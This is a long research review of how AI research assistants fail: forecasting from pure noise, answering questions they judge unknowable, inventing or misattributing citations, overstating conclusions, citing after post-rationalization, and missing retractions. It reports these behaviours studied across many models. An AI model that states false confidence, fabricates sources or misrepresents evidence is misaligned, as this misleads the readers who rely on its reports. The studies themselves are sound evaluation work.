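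The closest independent test is Liu's *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (November 2026). Liu gave four AI agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent could build forecasting models, then had to either say whether its model would beat the historical average or report that it had found nothing. In 110 of the simulated datasets, none of the predictors was related to returns.

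| | Reported a successful forecast from pure noise |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% |
| Standard statistical test | 8% |

The agents come from three developers, and two of the developers' models are recent, so the Claude models that Aggarwal tested are not the only ones that will forecast from worthless data. Liu used simulated data, so the absence of a signal was certain, whereas Aggarwal had to assume that share prices were unpredictable. But Liu did not compare invented data with real data, so the claim that models respond equally to both still rests on one author's work.

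Uninformative evidence can affect real decisions as well as forecasts. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that trading agents bought the shares with the best news, even though the news scores predicted nothing. The agents earned just as much when they were given no headlines.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar change with ordinary factual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Accuracy improved overall, so many of the extra answers were right. But when the text didn't contain enough information, the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

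### Asking first whether anyone can know

When asked, the models usually recognised that Aggarwal's questions were unpredictable. One version of the prompt told them to judge whether the answer could be known before acting. With the full panel, they judged 90% of the questions unknowable and then answered fewer than 1% of those. The overall answer rate fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%.

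So the models could make the judgment but often didn't use it when choosing what to do. Other experiments found the same problem. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found that models declined to answer about equally often at every penalty, even though their stated confidence was good enough to support a much better policy. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that good calibration doesn't prevent this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well calibrated but sometimes acted less consistently with its stated confidence than much smaller models did.

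Liu found no such disconnect. In all 3,990 runs of the main experiments with the commercial agents, the agent predicted success exactly when it gave its model at least a 50% chance, so making these agents act on their stated beliefs would change nothing. But the probabilities were too high. Agents that predicted success in the main simulation gave their models an average 59% to 69% chance of beating the historical average, and the models did so 35% to 48% of the time.

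Instructions can still help such agents avoid false reports, but they can also make the agents miss more real signals. Liu told the three commercial agents to predict success only if they could reject the absence of predictability at the 5% significance level, allowing for every model they had tried. False reports from noise dropped to between 0% and 3%. When one predictor explained 1% of the variation in returns, the share of cases in which Claude Opus 5.5 reported success fell from 74% to 45%. GPT-6.1 Terra's share dropped from 71% to 15%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's dropped from 59% to only 6%.

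Aggarwal found no measurable harm on answerable questions, but those questions only required reading the panel. Liu's weak signals are closer to the evidence in real forecasting, which is seldom either decisive or worthless, and there the harm was large.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) report a similar trade-off in *MisleadQA*. They gave six small open-weight models true statements that didn't apply to the question, such as a state's minimum wage in the wrong year. Even when a model had correctly judged in a separate task that a statement didn't apply, it gave the wrong answer suggested by that statement on 20.3% of the questions. Telling the models to use only applicable statements roughly halved these errors, mainly because the models declined to answer more often. It also lowered accuracy, even when the correct information was present.

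### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal also tried to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, to make this judgment. The training set had 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Some of the unpredictable cases included a detailed but useless panel. Aggarwal matched these with cases in which the panel settled the question, so that the model could not learn to decline whenever it saw a panel.

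On the original 40 share-price questions, the trained model never answered at any level of evidence. With 40 questions, its true rate of answering could still be as high as 8.8%. When it saw two prices, it chose a pointless web search on 27 of the 40 questions.

Aggarwal wrote 240 more questions to check whether the model had merely learned to decline questions about the future. Some were about future events that anyone can work out, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Others were about hidden facts in the present, such as the result of a die already rolled and covered. The model answered 95.8% of the answerable future questions and declined all the unanswerable present ones, so it wasn't declining questions just because they contained the word "will".

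The model's good behaviour depended on writing out its reasoning. When the prompt asked for only a decision and a probability, the model wrote no reasoning, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78% across 11 trained versions. Most versions still rarely answered the unpredictable questions, but they often chose a web search instead of declining.

The stated confidence was unreliable under this prompt too. Seven versions trained on the full set averaged 84.0% confidence on answerable questions but were right on only 57.2% of them. Their training examples used only two probabilities, 90% for Yes and 10% for No, which probably trained them to state high confidence.

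The worst failure came from a version trained on the 516 cases left after Aggarwal removed 24 about sport. Under the restrictive prompt, it answered all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and weather that came with a panel. Its probabilities were on average 18.5 points away from 50%, compared with 7.7 points for the 12 untrained models on the share-price questions. Another version trained on the same 516 cases answered none of the cryptocurrency questions, so one successful training run doesn't show that the next will be safe.

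## Citations that are invented, unsupportive or unused

Language models often supply a citation when they have no source for a claim. They could disclose the lack of a source instead, just as a forecaster without useful evidence can decline to give a probability. The model may invent the citation or cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. The hardest problem to detect is a source that supports the claim but had no influence on what the model wrote.

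### References that do not exist

Invented references now appear in published medical research. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers citing a nonexistent paper rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

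The team extracted 125.6 million references and, HealthDay reports, checked the 97.1 million that had an identification number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented. Many of the invented references paired a plausible title with the number of an unrelated paper.

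News reports often mention a twelvefold increase in invented references, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. That figure evidently counts references rather than papers, since only one paper in 277, or 36 per 10,000, contained an invented reference. The share of such papers rose about tenfold.

The true numbers are probably higher, because the audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed number. It also couldn't establish who or what invented the references. Practical Neurology lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes alongside careless use of AI. The timing is consistent with AI use but doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

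By May 2026, publishers had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, none because of the references (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*). The flagged papers include 79 systematic reviews, which can influence treatment guidelines.

### How often AI tools invent references

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a given model invents a reference, which an audit of published papers can't show. The team removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. Software looked up each title in four indexes, and reviewers checked the near matches. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that didn't exist. The rate for the five models released in 2026 was 35.3%.

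This test may be harder than ordinary use. Fifty of the 69 missing references were fake citations that had already appeared in print, so there may be no real paper that fits those passages. The models rarely repeated those fakes and usually made up new ones.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. As a share of the requests it answered, its rate was

$$\frac{10.2}{100 - 52.1} \approx 21.3\%$$

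Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom declined and invented 13.0% of the references it gave. A reference from Sonnet is therefore more likely to be real than one from Opus, even though Opus invented fewer per request because it declined more often.

References to real papers had errors too. Among those with a working identifier, only 48.3% had the right journal, year and authors. The model typically named the first author correctly and made up the others, an error that searching for the title alone would not reveal.

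Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, also found large differences between models. In March 2026 they turned search off, asked three models for references on ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes, and told them not to fabricate any. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. More than half of the invented references had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others. If invented references in published papers follow the same pattern, the *Lancet* audit missed many of them.

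Search lowers these rates considerably. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses instead of titles. They counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had never saved it. For eight models with search, the rates ranged from 3.0% to 8.8%, and the overall rate was 4.8%. Deep research agents had a higher rate on average.

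Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented, which pushes the figures up. Most of the models also date from 2024 and 2025. Fixing dead links takes little effort, though. When the researchers gave three models a tool that tests each link, and let them replace the ones that failed, the share of dead links fell to below 1%, from between 4.9% and 16.0%.

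In medical tests, how often AI tools invent references varies by product. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence, a service built for medical questions, invented some references. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, all 47 of OpenEvidence's references were real, while DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39. The default version of ChatGPT-5 invented 7.1% of 2,736 references in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*.

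The number of references requested can also affect whether a tool invents some. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in lists of up to ten cardiology papers. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented 17% of the references, all of them after the eleventh entry. A tool may run out of relevant papers and invent more to fill the list.

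Newer models can invent more references than older ones when search is off. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared 2025 and 2026 models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on research mathematics without internet access. The 2026 models cited far more, and their answers contained more invented references. The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so the models learn to cite habitually, even when they can't search. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly.

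### Checking whether a source supports a claim

Catching an unsupportive source takes more work than catching an invented one. The usual procedure starts by splitting the answer into single claims and matching each with its citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, do this with software that parses the report's formatting and then fetches every cited page. A language model then judges whether the facts, numbers and dates in each claim match the page.

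Two scores usually summarise the judgments:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations support}}{\text{claims that need a citation}}$$

Suppose an answer about the malaria vaccine makes ten claims that need a source. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Deleting the two bad citations would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 60%, so an evaluator needs both scores.

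Results from different papers are hard to compare because the rules for scoring citations vary. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, while other researchers apply it only to the nearest sentence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its judge to count a citation towards precision if it supports some key points of the claim, but a stricter judge would reject many of those citations.

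### Support rates for research assistants

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents with web search. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
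| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on GPT-5.4's citations will find working links and relevant pages, but more than half of those pages fail the fact check. The true support rates may be somewhat higher, because the judge marked a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. The relevance check also used pages cut to 5,000 characters, and if the fact check did too, it would have missed facts further down the page.

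Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, ran a stricter medical test in September. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. After each claim, the model had to copy the supporting words from the guideline so that a doctor could check the claim without opening the guideline itself. Software confirmed that the quotes were genuine, and another language model judged whether each quote alone supported its claim.

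| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Quote supports at least part | Quote supports everything | Everything, after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5's 37.1% is low mostly because it quoted too little, not because it made up the other claims. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, they found full support for 85.1%. For example, the model might have written that a vaccine cut severe malaria by 60% in children under five, but quoted a sentence that gave the 60% and left out the age group. A doctor would still have to open the source to check it.

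Developers can improve citations somewhat with simple changes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tested two modest modifications to a research system called AI-Q. One added guidance about citations to the prompt. Each modification raised citation recall by 5%, and they raised precision by 3% to 7%.

### Conclusions stronger than their sources

Checking each claim against its source can miss a conclusion that the sources together don't support. Suppose one trial finds that a vaccine prevents severe malaria and another finds that bed nets do. An assistant might cite both and conclude that combining them will nearly eliminate severe cases. Both sources are real and relevant, but neither trial tested the combination.

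Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this *smoothing* in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They extract a report's main conclusions and search all the documents it cites twice, once for supporting evidence and once for limits and contradictions. A language model then scores each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a material overstatement. On questions about AI research, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

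These shares are probably too high, because when the judge found a material overstatement, a human annotator agreed only 62% of the time. The broad ranking of systems probably still holds, because the differences between them are large.

Newer models make similar mistakes when describing earlier research. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference and asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had studied them. The systems could search for any source except the paper that answered the question. In one case, GPT-6 Sol replied "Yes—substantially" and cited a study that had tested different situations with far more data about each person.

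Across these questions, the assistants described 43 cited papers as answering the question completely or in all but one important respect. An independent check found that 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, with the full text where available, the models rejected 31 of those 34.

The models could usually identify the overstatement but made it anyway, much as Aggarwal's models identified unpredictable questions and still answered them. GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions to be open when it had to reply yes or no, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Zyskind then used a template to build each answer from the model's yes-or-no judgment and its checks of the papers, which raised the share to 95%. Asking the systems to begin with their judgment helped much less, because they then described earlier work as having done most of the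 research.

### Sources that had no influence on the answer

A citation can pass all these checks and still misrepresent where a claim came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give a formal definition. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from retrieved passages.) Let *A* be the set of retrieved documents, *s* a statement in the answer and *a* the document it cites. The citation is faithful if

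- *a* is in *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal influence on *s*.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it a document that names Berlin. If the model takes the answer from the document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If it takes the answer from its training and then looks for a document that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the text and the citation are identical in both cases.

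The definition suggests two tests. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should change its statement or rely on something else. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. The model first answered questions using five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document unrelated to the statement. They ran the model again and checked whether it cited the altered document for the same statement.

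The original phrase reappeared in the new answer 63% to 70% of the time. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it.

The paper's test measures how often planting a few words in a document leads the model to cite it. The model's ordinary citations involve no planted words, so the test doesn't measure how many citations lack faithfulness, which the paper's summary puts at up to 57%. A model that often cites documents with planted words may still cite the right document most of the time.

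### The missing control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. They measured how often the model cites the same passage when nobody has planted anything, and subtracted:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

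Khan and Bhuyan's base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. It received five passages for each question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan copied the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence and added them to a passage that the sentence didn't cite.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited the first passage, from the article about Ledger. Another passage summarised an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of the cartoon passage, the model gave the same answer but cited that passage instead, although the Ledger passage was still there.

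In the main test, the researchers planted four words in retrieved passages that the answer hadn't cited for that sentence. The model's output involves no randomness, so removing the words restores the original answer, which didn't cite the passage. The control rate is therefore essentially zero by design, and the planted words caused all the switches: 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia and the last uses other web pages.

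The control makes a large difference when the altered passage is one that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan first counted any citation of that passage in the new answer and found rates of 79% to 90% with planted words. The rate without planted words was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer cited. Planting the words therefore made citations less common, although the first figures alone would suggest that planted words almost always attract a citation. On RAGTruth, for instance, the model cited the passage in 558 of 623 cases with planted words and in all 623 without them.

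Counting only citations attached to the right sentence lowered the control rate to almost zero and gave a planting effect of 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. Post-rationalization still occurred in these cases, but far less often than the raw figure implied.

The control can't explain why Wallat and colleagues' 57% is so much higher than 14%. Their main comparison also used documents that the first answer hadn't cited, and they looked for a citation attached to the same statement, so a control would probably have been near zero there too. Part of the difference is that the 57% excludes cases where the phrase didn't reappear. If the model cited the altered document in none of those, the rate over all cases would be about 36% to 40%. Another likely reason is that Command R+ can cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the altered document without dropping the original, whereas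 Khan and Bhuyan's model had to switch.

Khan and Bhuyan's own test has limits as well. The planted words always came at the end of a passage, so the model may have been responding partly to their position. The researchers also acknowledge a more charitable interpretation. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and the cartoon passage did contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following instructions badly rather than answering from memory. The test shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

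### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. Then they copied activations from one run into the other to see which of them made the model more or less likely to add a citation.

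Early in its processing, the model detected that a name in the question also appeared in the document, and this match strongly affected whether it cited the document. Activations at the answer word were not among those that affected the citation most. The process that selects the citation may therefore run partly in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

The design makes name matching look especially important because the unrelated documents were sentences about other subjects, so checking for the name was enough to tell the two kinds of document apart. The experiment doesn't show what the model would do with a document about Uganda that leaves out the capital. The Heath Ledger case is closer to that, and a few matching words were enough there.

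### Rewarding only the answer

Developers increasingly train search agents by letting them search, read and answer, then rewarding them when a program finds that the final answer matches a known one. It would be convenient if this also taught them to cite the passages they used. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, all trained from the same base model:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
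|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was reliably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3 points worse than the base model.

The reward explains this well enough. An agent that finds the right answer gets the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one. R-Search's training also rewards steps in the search, but not the link between a sentence and its citation. Accuracy scores have the same gap, and training builds it into the system.

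The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so a small improvement remains possible. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' own search and gave every model the same five passages. That made the comparison fair, but the agents had learned to search repeatedly, and Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions. The agents might cite differently when they can run their own searches.

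Khan and Bhuyan propose adding a penalty during training whenever a citation follows planted words. This would take few resources because it needs no human or AI judge. But if the words always came at the end of a passage, a model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the endings, so developers would have to vary the position.

### Does an unused source harm the reader?

For someone checking a single fact, an unused source may do no harm. If the Okafor and Lind trial exists and found a 60% reduction in severe malaria, the reader can open it and confirm the figure, whether the system took the number from the trial or generated it first and found the trial afterwards. People often write from memory and look up the reference later. Some AI systems are designed to write an answer first and then search for support, an approach that Wallat and colleagues class as unfaithful by design.

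A citation can mislead readers who take it as a sign that the system weighed the evidence. Suppose three trials of a vaccine found reductions of 60%, 16% and 10%. A system that produces the 60% figure from memory and then searches for a source to support it will cite the first trial. The citation is real and supports the claim, so checking the source would reveal no problem. But the system would have written the same sentence whatever the other two trials had found, and the reader can't know that.

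Van Dort and Heuss point out that readers who can't judge a technical source are the most vulnerable to bad citations, because they rely on a source being cited at all. If a journal later retracts a cited trial, it is also hard to know what to do about the system's conclusion, which may never have depended on the trial.

Direct evidence of harm is scarce, but Singha Roy and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. The systems worked mostly from search results, and Luna's typical result was an extract of about 585 characters, too short to include most of a paper's qualifications. The researchers then had both systems write the reports again under different conditions:

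| Material overstatements | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions to match claims to the evidence | 26% | 44% |
| With the full text of the cited documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

This experiment is more about shallow reading than unused sources, because a system that has read only an extract may still have used it. It does suggest that readers get more accurate conclusions when a system works through the documents it cites. The largest improvement came when the system had the full text and the prompt also told it to respect that text. Having the full text alone wasn't enough.

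The reader can usually rely on a supportive source for a single fact without asking how the system found it. But the conclusion of a literature summary or a forecast depends on weighing several sources, so it matters which of them the system used.

Systems could also be more open about what they wrote from memory. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. Asta, a research assistant from the institute Ai2, already labels some claims "LLM memory" when it has found no relevant passage, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). A reader who sees that label knows to look for a source before relying on the claim.

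## Retracted papers in AI literature answers

An assistant can report the result of the Okafor and Lind trial accurately and base its conclusion on that result, yet still misinform the reader because the journal has retracted the paper. Checking that the trial exists, supports the claim and influenced the answer would not reveal the retraction.

A journal normally leaves a retracted paper online with a label, but copies that people or companies saved earlier don't get the label. Anyone using a saved copy has to check elsewhere whether the paper is still valid.

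### How retraction notices travel

Retraction notices come from publishers, whose practices differ. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) compares 46,087 retractions and reports differences on every measure it examines. Caitlin Bakker, an expert on research tools, told MIT Technology Review in *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) that publishers use labels such as "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern" as well as "retracted", for many different reasons.

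Once a publisher labels a paper as retracted, databases have to copy the label. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article*, published in 2021, checked 150 retracted papers in six databases. PubMed labelled all 150. Web of Science labelled 59% of the 138 it held, Scopus half of its 146, and the nursing database CINAHL none of its 23. According to *Continued use of retracted papers*, 12% of the retracted papers' PDFs on the publishers' own websites had no label. Some databases do much better now, but *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, from 2024, still found that publishers left more than 20% of full texts unmarked.

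The main list of retractions is the Retraction Watch database, which has well over 50,000 entries. Crossref, which registers identifiers for most scholarly papers, acquired it in 2023 and distributes it free. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, avoids calling it comprehensive because people compile it by hand.

Many AI tools get their data from downstream catalogues such as OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly papers. OpenAlex now flags nearly all retractions on the central list. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that it flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers.

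A catalogue can also mistakenly flag valid papers as retracted. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2024), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, traced one such error to how OpenAlex handled Crossref's records. Crossref distinguished retractions from corrections and expressions of concern, but OpenAlex reduced them all to one true-or-false field, so any update marked a paper as retracted. From December 2023 to March 2024, about 2,300 records were wrong. One was for the widely cited paper that introduced a laboratory test for the COVID-19 virus, which had needed only minor corrections. A research assistant that automatically removed every flagged paper would have excluded it.

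Retraction notices often don't reach training data. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 12,200 of them. In a sample of 145 papers, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. That percentage is approximate because an AI model did the reading, with few human checks. A model's other training data may also include news reports of a retraction.

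Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* that the typical retracted clinical trial is retracted 21 months after publication. A model trained during those months learns the result as an ordinary finding.

A company's stored copy of a paper can go out of date in the same way. In 2025, librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre, looked up a breast cancer paper that its journal had just retracted. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* reports that the research tool SciSpace offered a PDF with no retraction mark, apparently an earlier saved copy. When they asked the tool's chat function whether the journal had retracted the paper, it replied, "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper."

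### Models working from memory

A model without search can recognise a retracted paper only if it learned about the retraction in training. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether models recognised 161 retracted papers, chosen because they had attracted a lot of public attention. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the test favoured the models. Thelwall gave each model a paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

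| Model | Said "retracted" | Said "not retracted" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 | 88% |

Asking several models would not help much, because they tended to flag the same papers. A user who trusted a warning from any of the three would have caught 36 of the 161 papers, or 22%, compared with 18% using GPT OSS alone.

Even when the models answered correctly, their explanations were usually wrong. Gemma 3 correctly said that a famous paper on superconductivity had been retracted, but gave fabricated data as the reason, whereas the journal's notice concerned the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. When the models answered "not retracted", they often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, but an abstract written before a retraction would never mention it.

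Gemma 3 and GPT OSS report methodological errors in too many papers for their warnings to identify the retracted ones. Thelwall asked the same three models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 reported some in at least 97% of the articles from every journal, and GPT OSS did so in over 90% for most journals.

Users seldom ask whether a paper has been retracted. *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, by Khedkar, describes an earlier study in which Thelwall's team asked ChatGPT to rate the quality of 217 articles that were retracted or had raised serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, and 190 of the articles got ratings at or near the top of the scale, according to Horizons, a Swiss research magazine. When the team asked whether claims from retracted articles were true, ChatGPT called them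 at least partly true or consistent with research almost two thirds of the time, and false in 1% of cases.

### A 99.5% score for catching nothing

Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted. On the two sets together, a program that always answers "not retracted" has an accuracy of

$$\frac{34{,}070}{34{,}070 + 161} = \frac{34{,}070}{34{,}231} \approx 99.5\%$$

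although it misses every retracted paper. A perfect detector could improve on this by only half a percentage point.

A model that catches some retracted papers can even have lower accuracy than the program. Suppose it catches 29, as GPT OSS did, and wrongly flags 40 valid papers, as GPT OSS did in a separate run with full texts. Its accuracy would be 99.50%, compared with the program's 99.53%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting the two error rates separately or by combining them in Youden's *J*, which is 0 for the program and about 0.18 for this model.

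Scores for citations run into the same difficulty. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a retraction-aware score for AI systems that do research:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\text{all citations offered as support}}$$

Chauhan estimates that a system that draws broadly on the literature may often score about 0.998, simply because retractions are rare. The score becomes informative on contested topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.

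False alarms were rare in Thelwall's test. When given titles and abstracts, the three models together flagged valid articles as retracted 28 times in almost 49,000 answers. But the models often supported a false alarm with an invented retraction notice. In one such notice, a model accused a valid mathematics article of copying text, equations and figures from earlier work.

Konradin Metze and colleagues found far more false alarms with a different set of papers. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist who has the most retractions on Retraction Watch's list. Another 50 were valid papers by Boldt, and the rest were by other authors named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted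 papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of the other authors' papers as retracted.

At those rates, roughly three in ten warnings would be false. The chatbots' answers probably depended in part on the author's name, which Thelwall's prompts left out. When Metze's team queried seven of the chatbots again three months later, some now hedged by calling papers "worth double-checking", which still leaves the user to look the papers up.

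### Tools that can look up a paper

A tool with search has an easier task, because it can look up whether a paper has been retracted. Weikuan Gu's team at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. It referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four products that people use for research questions based on the same 21 papers. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2's ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the products mentioned a retraction.

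Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. In a repeat test in August, it cited 5 of the retracted papers, down from 18. Nothing suggests that its language model had become better at evaluating research, so the new data probably account for most of the improvement.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison. It was published in May, but the tests ran from June to September 2025. The researchers chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted, and asked nine free tools five questions about each. The first two questions used only keywords to ask for an overview of the topic and for relevant articles. The third named the paper and asked for a summary. The last two asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why. The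 researchers asked every question twice.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct (of 15) | Papers in overviews without a warning (of 15) | Answers whose rating changed on repeat (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
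| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

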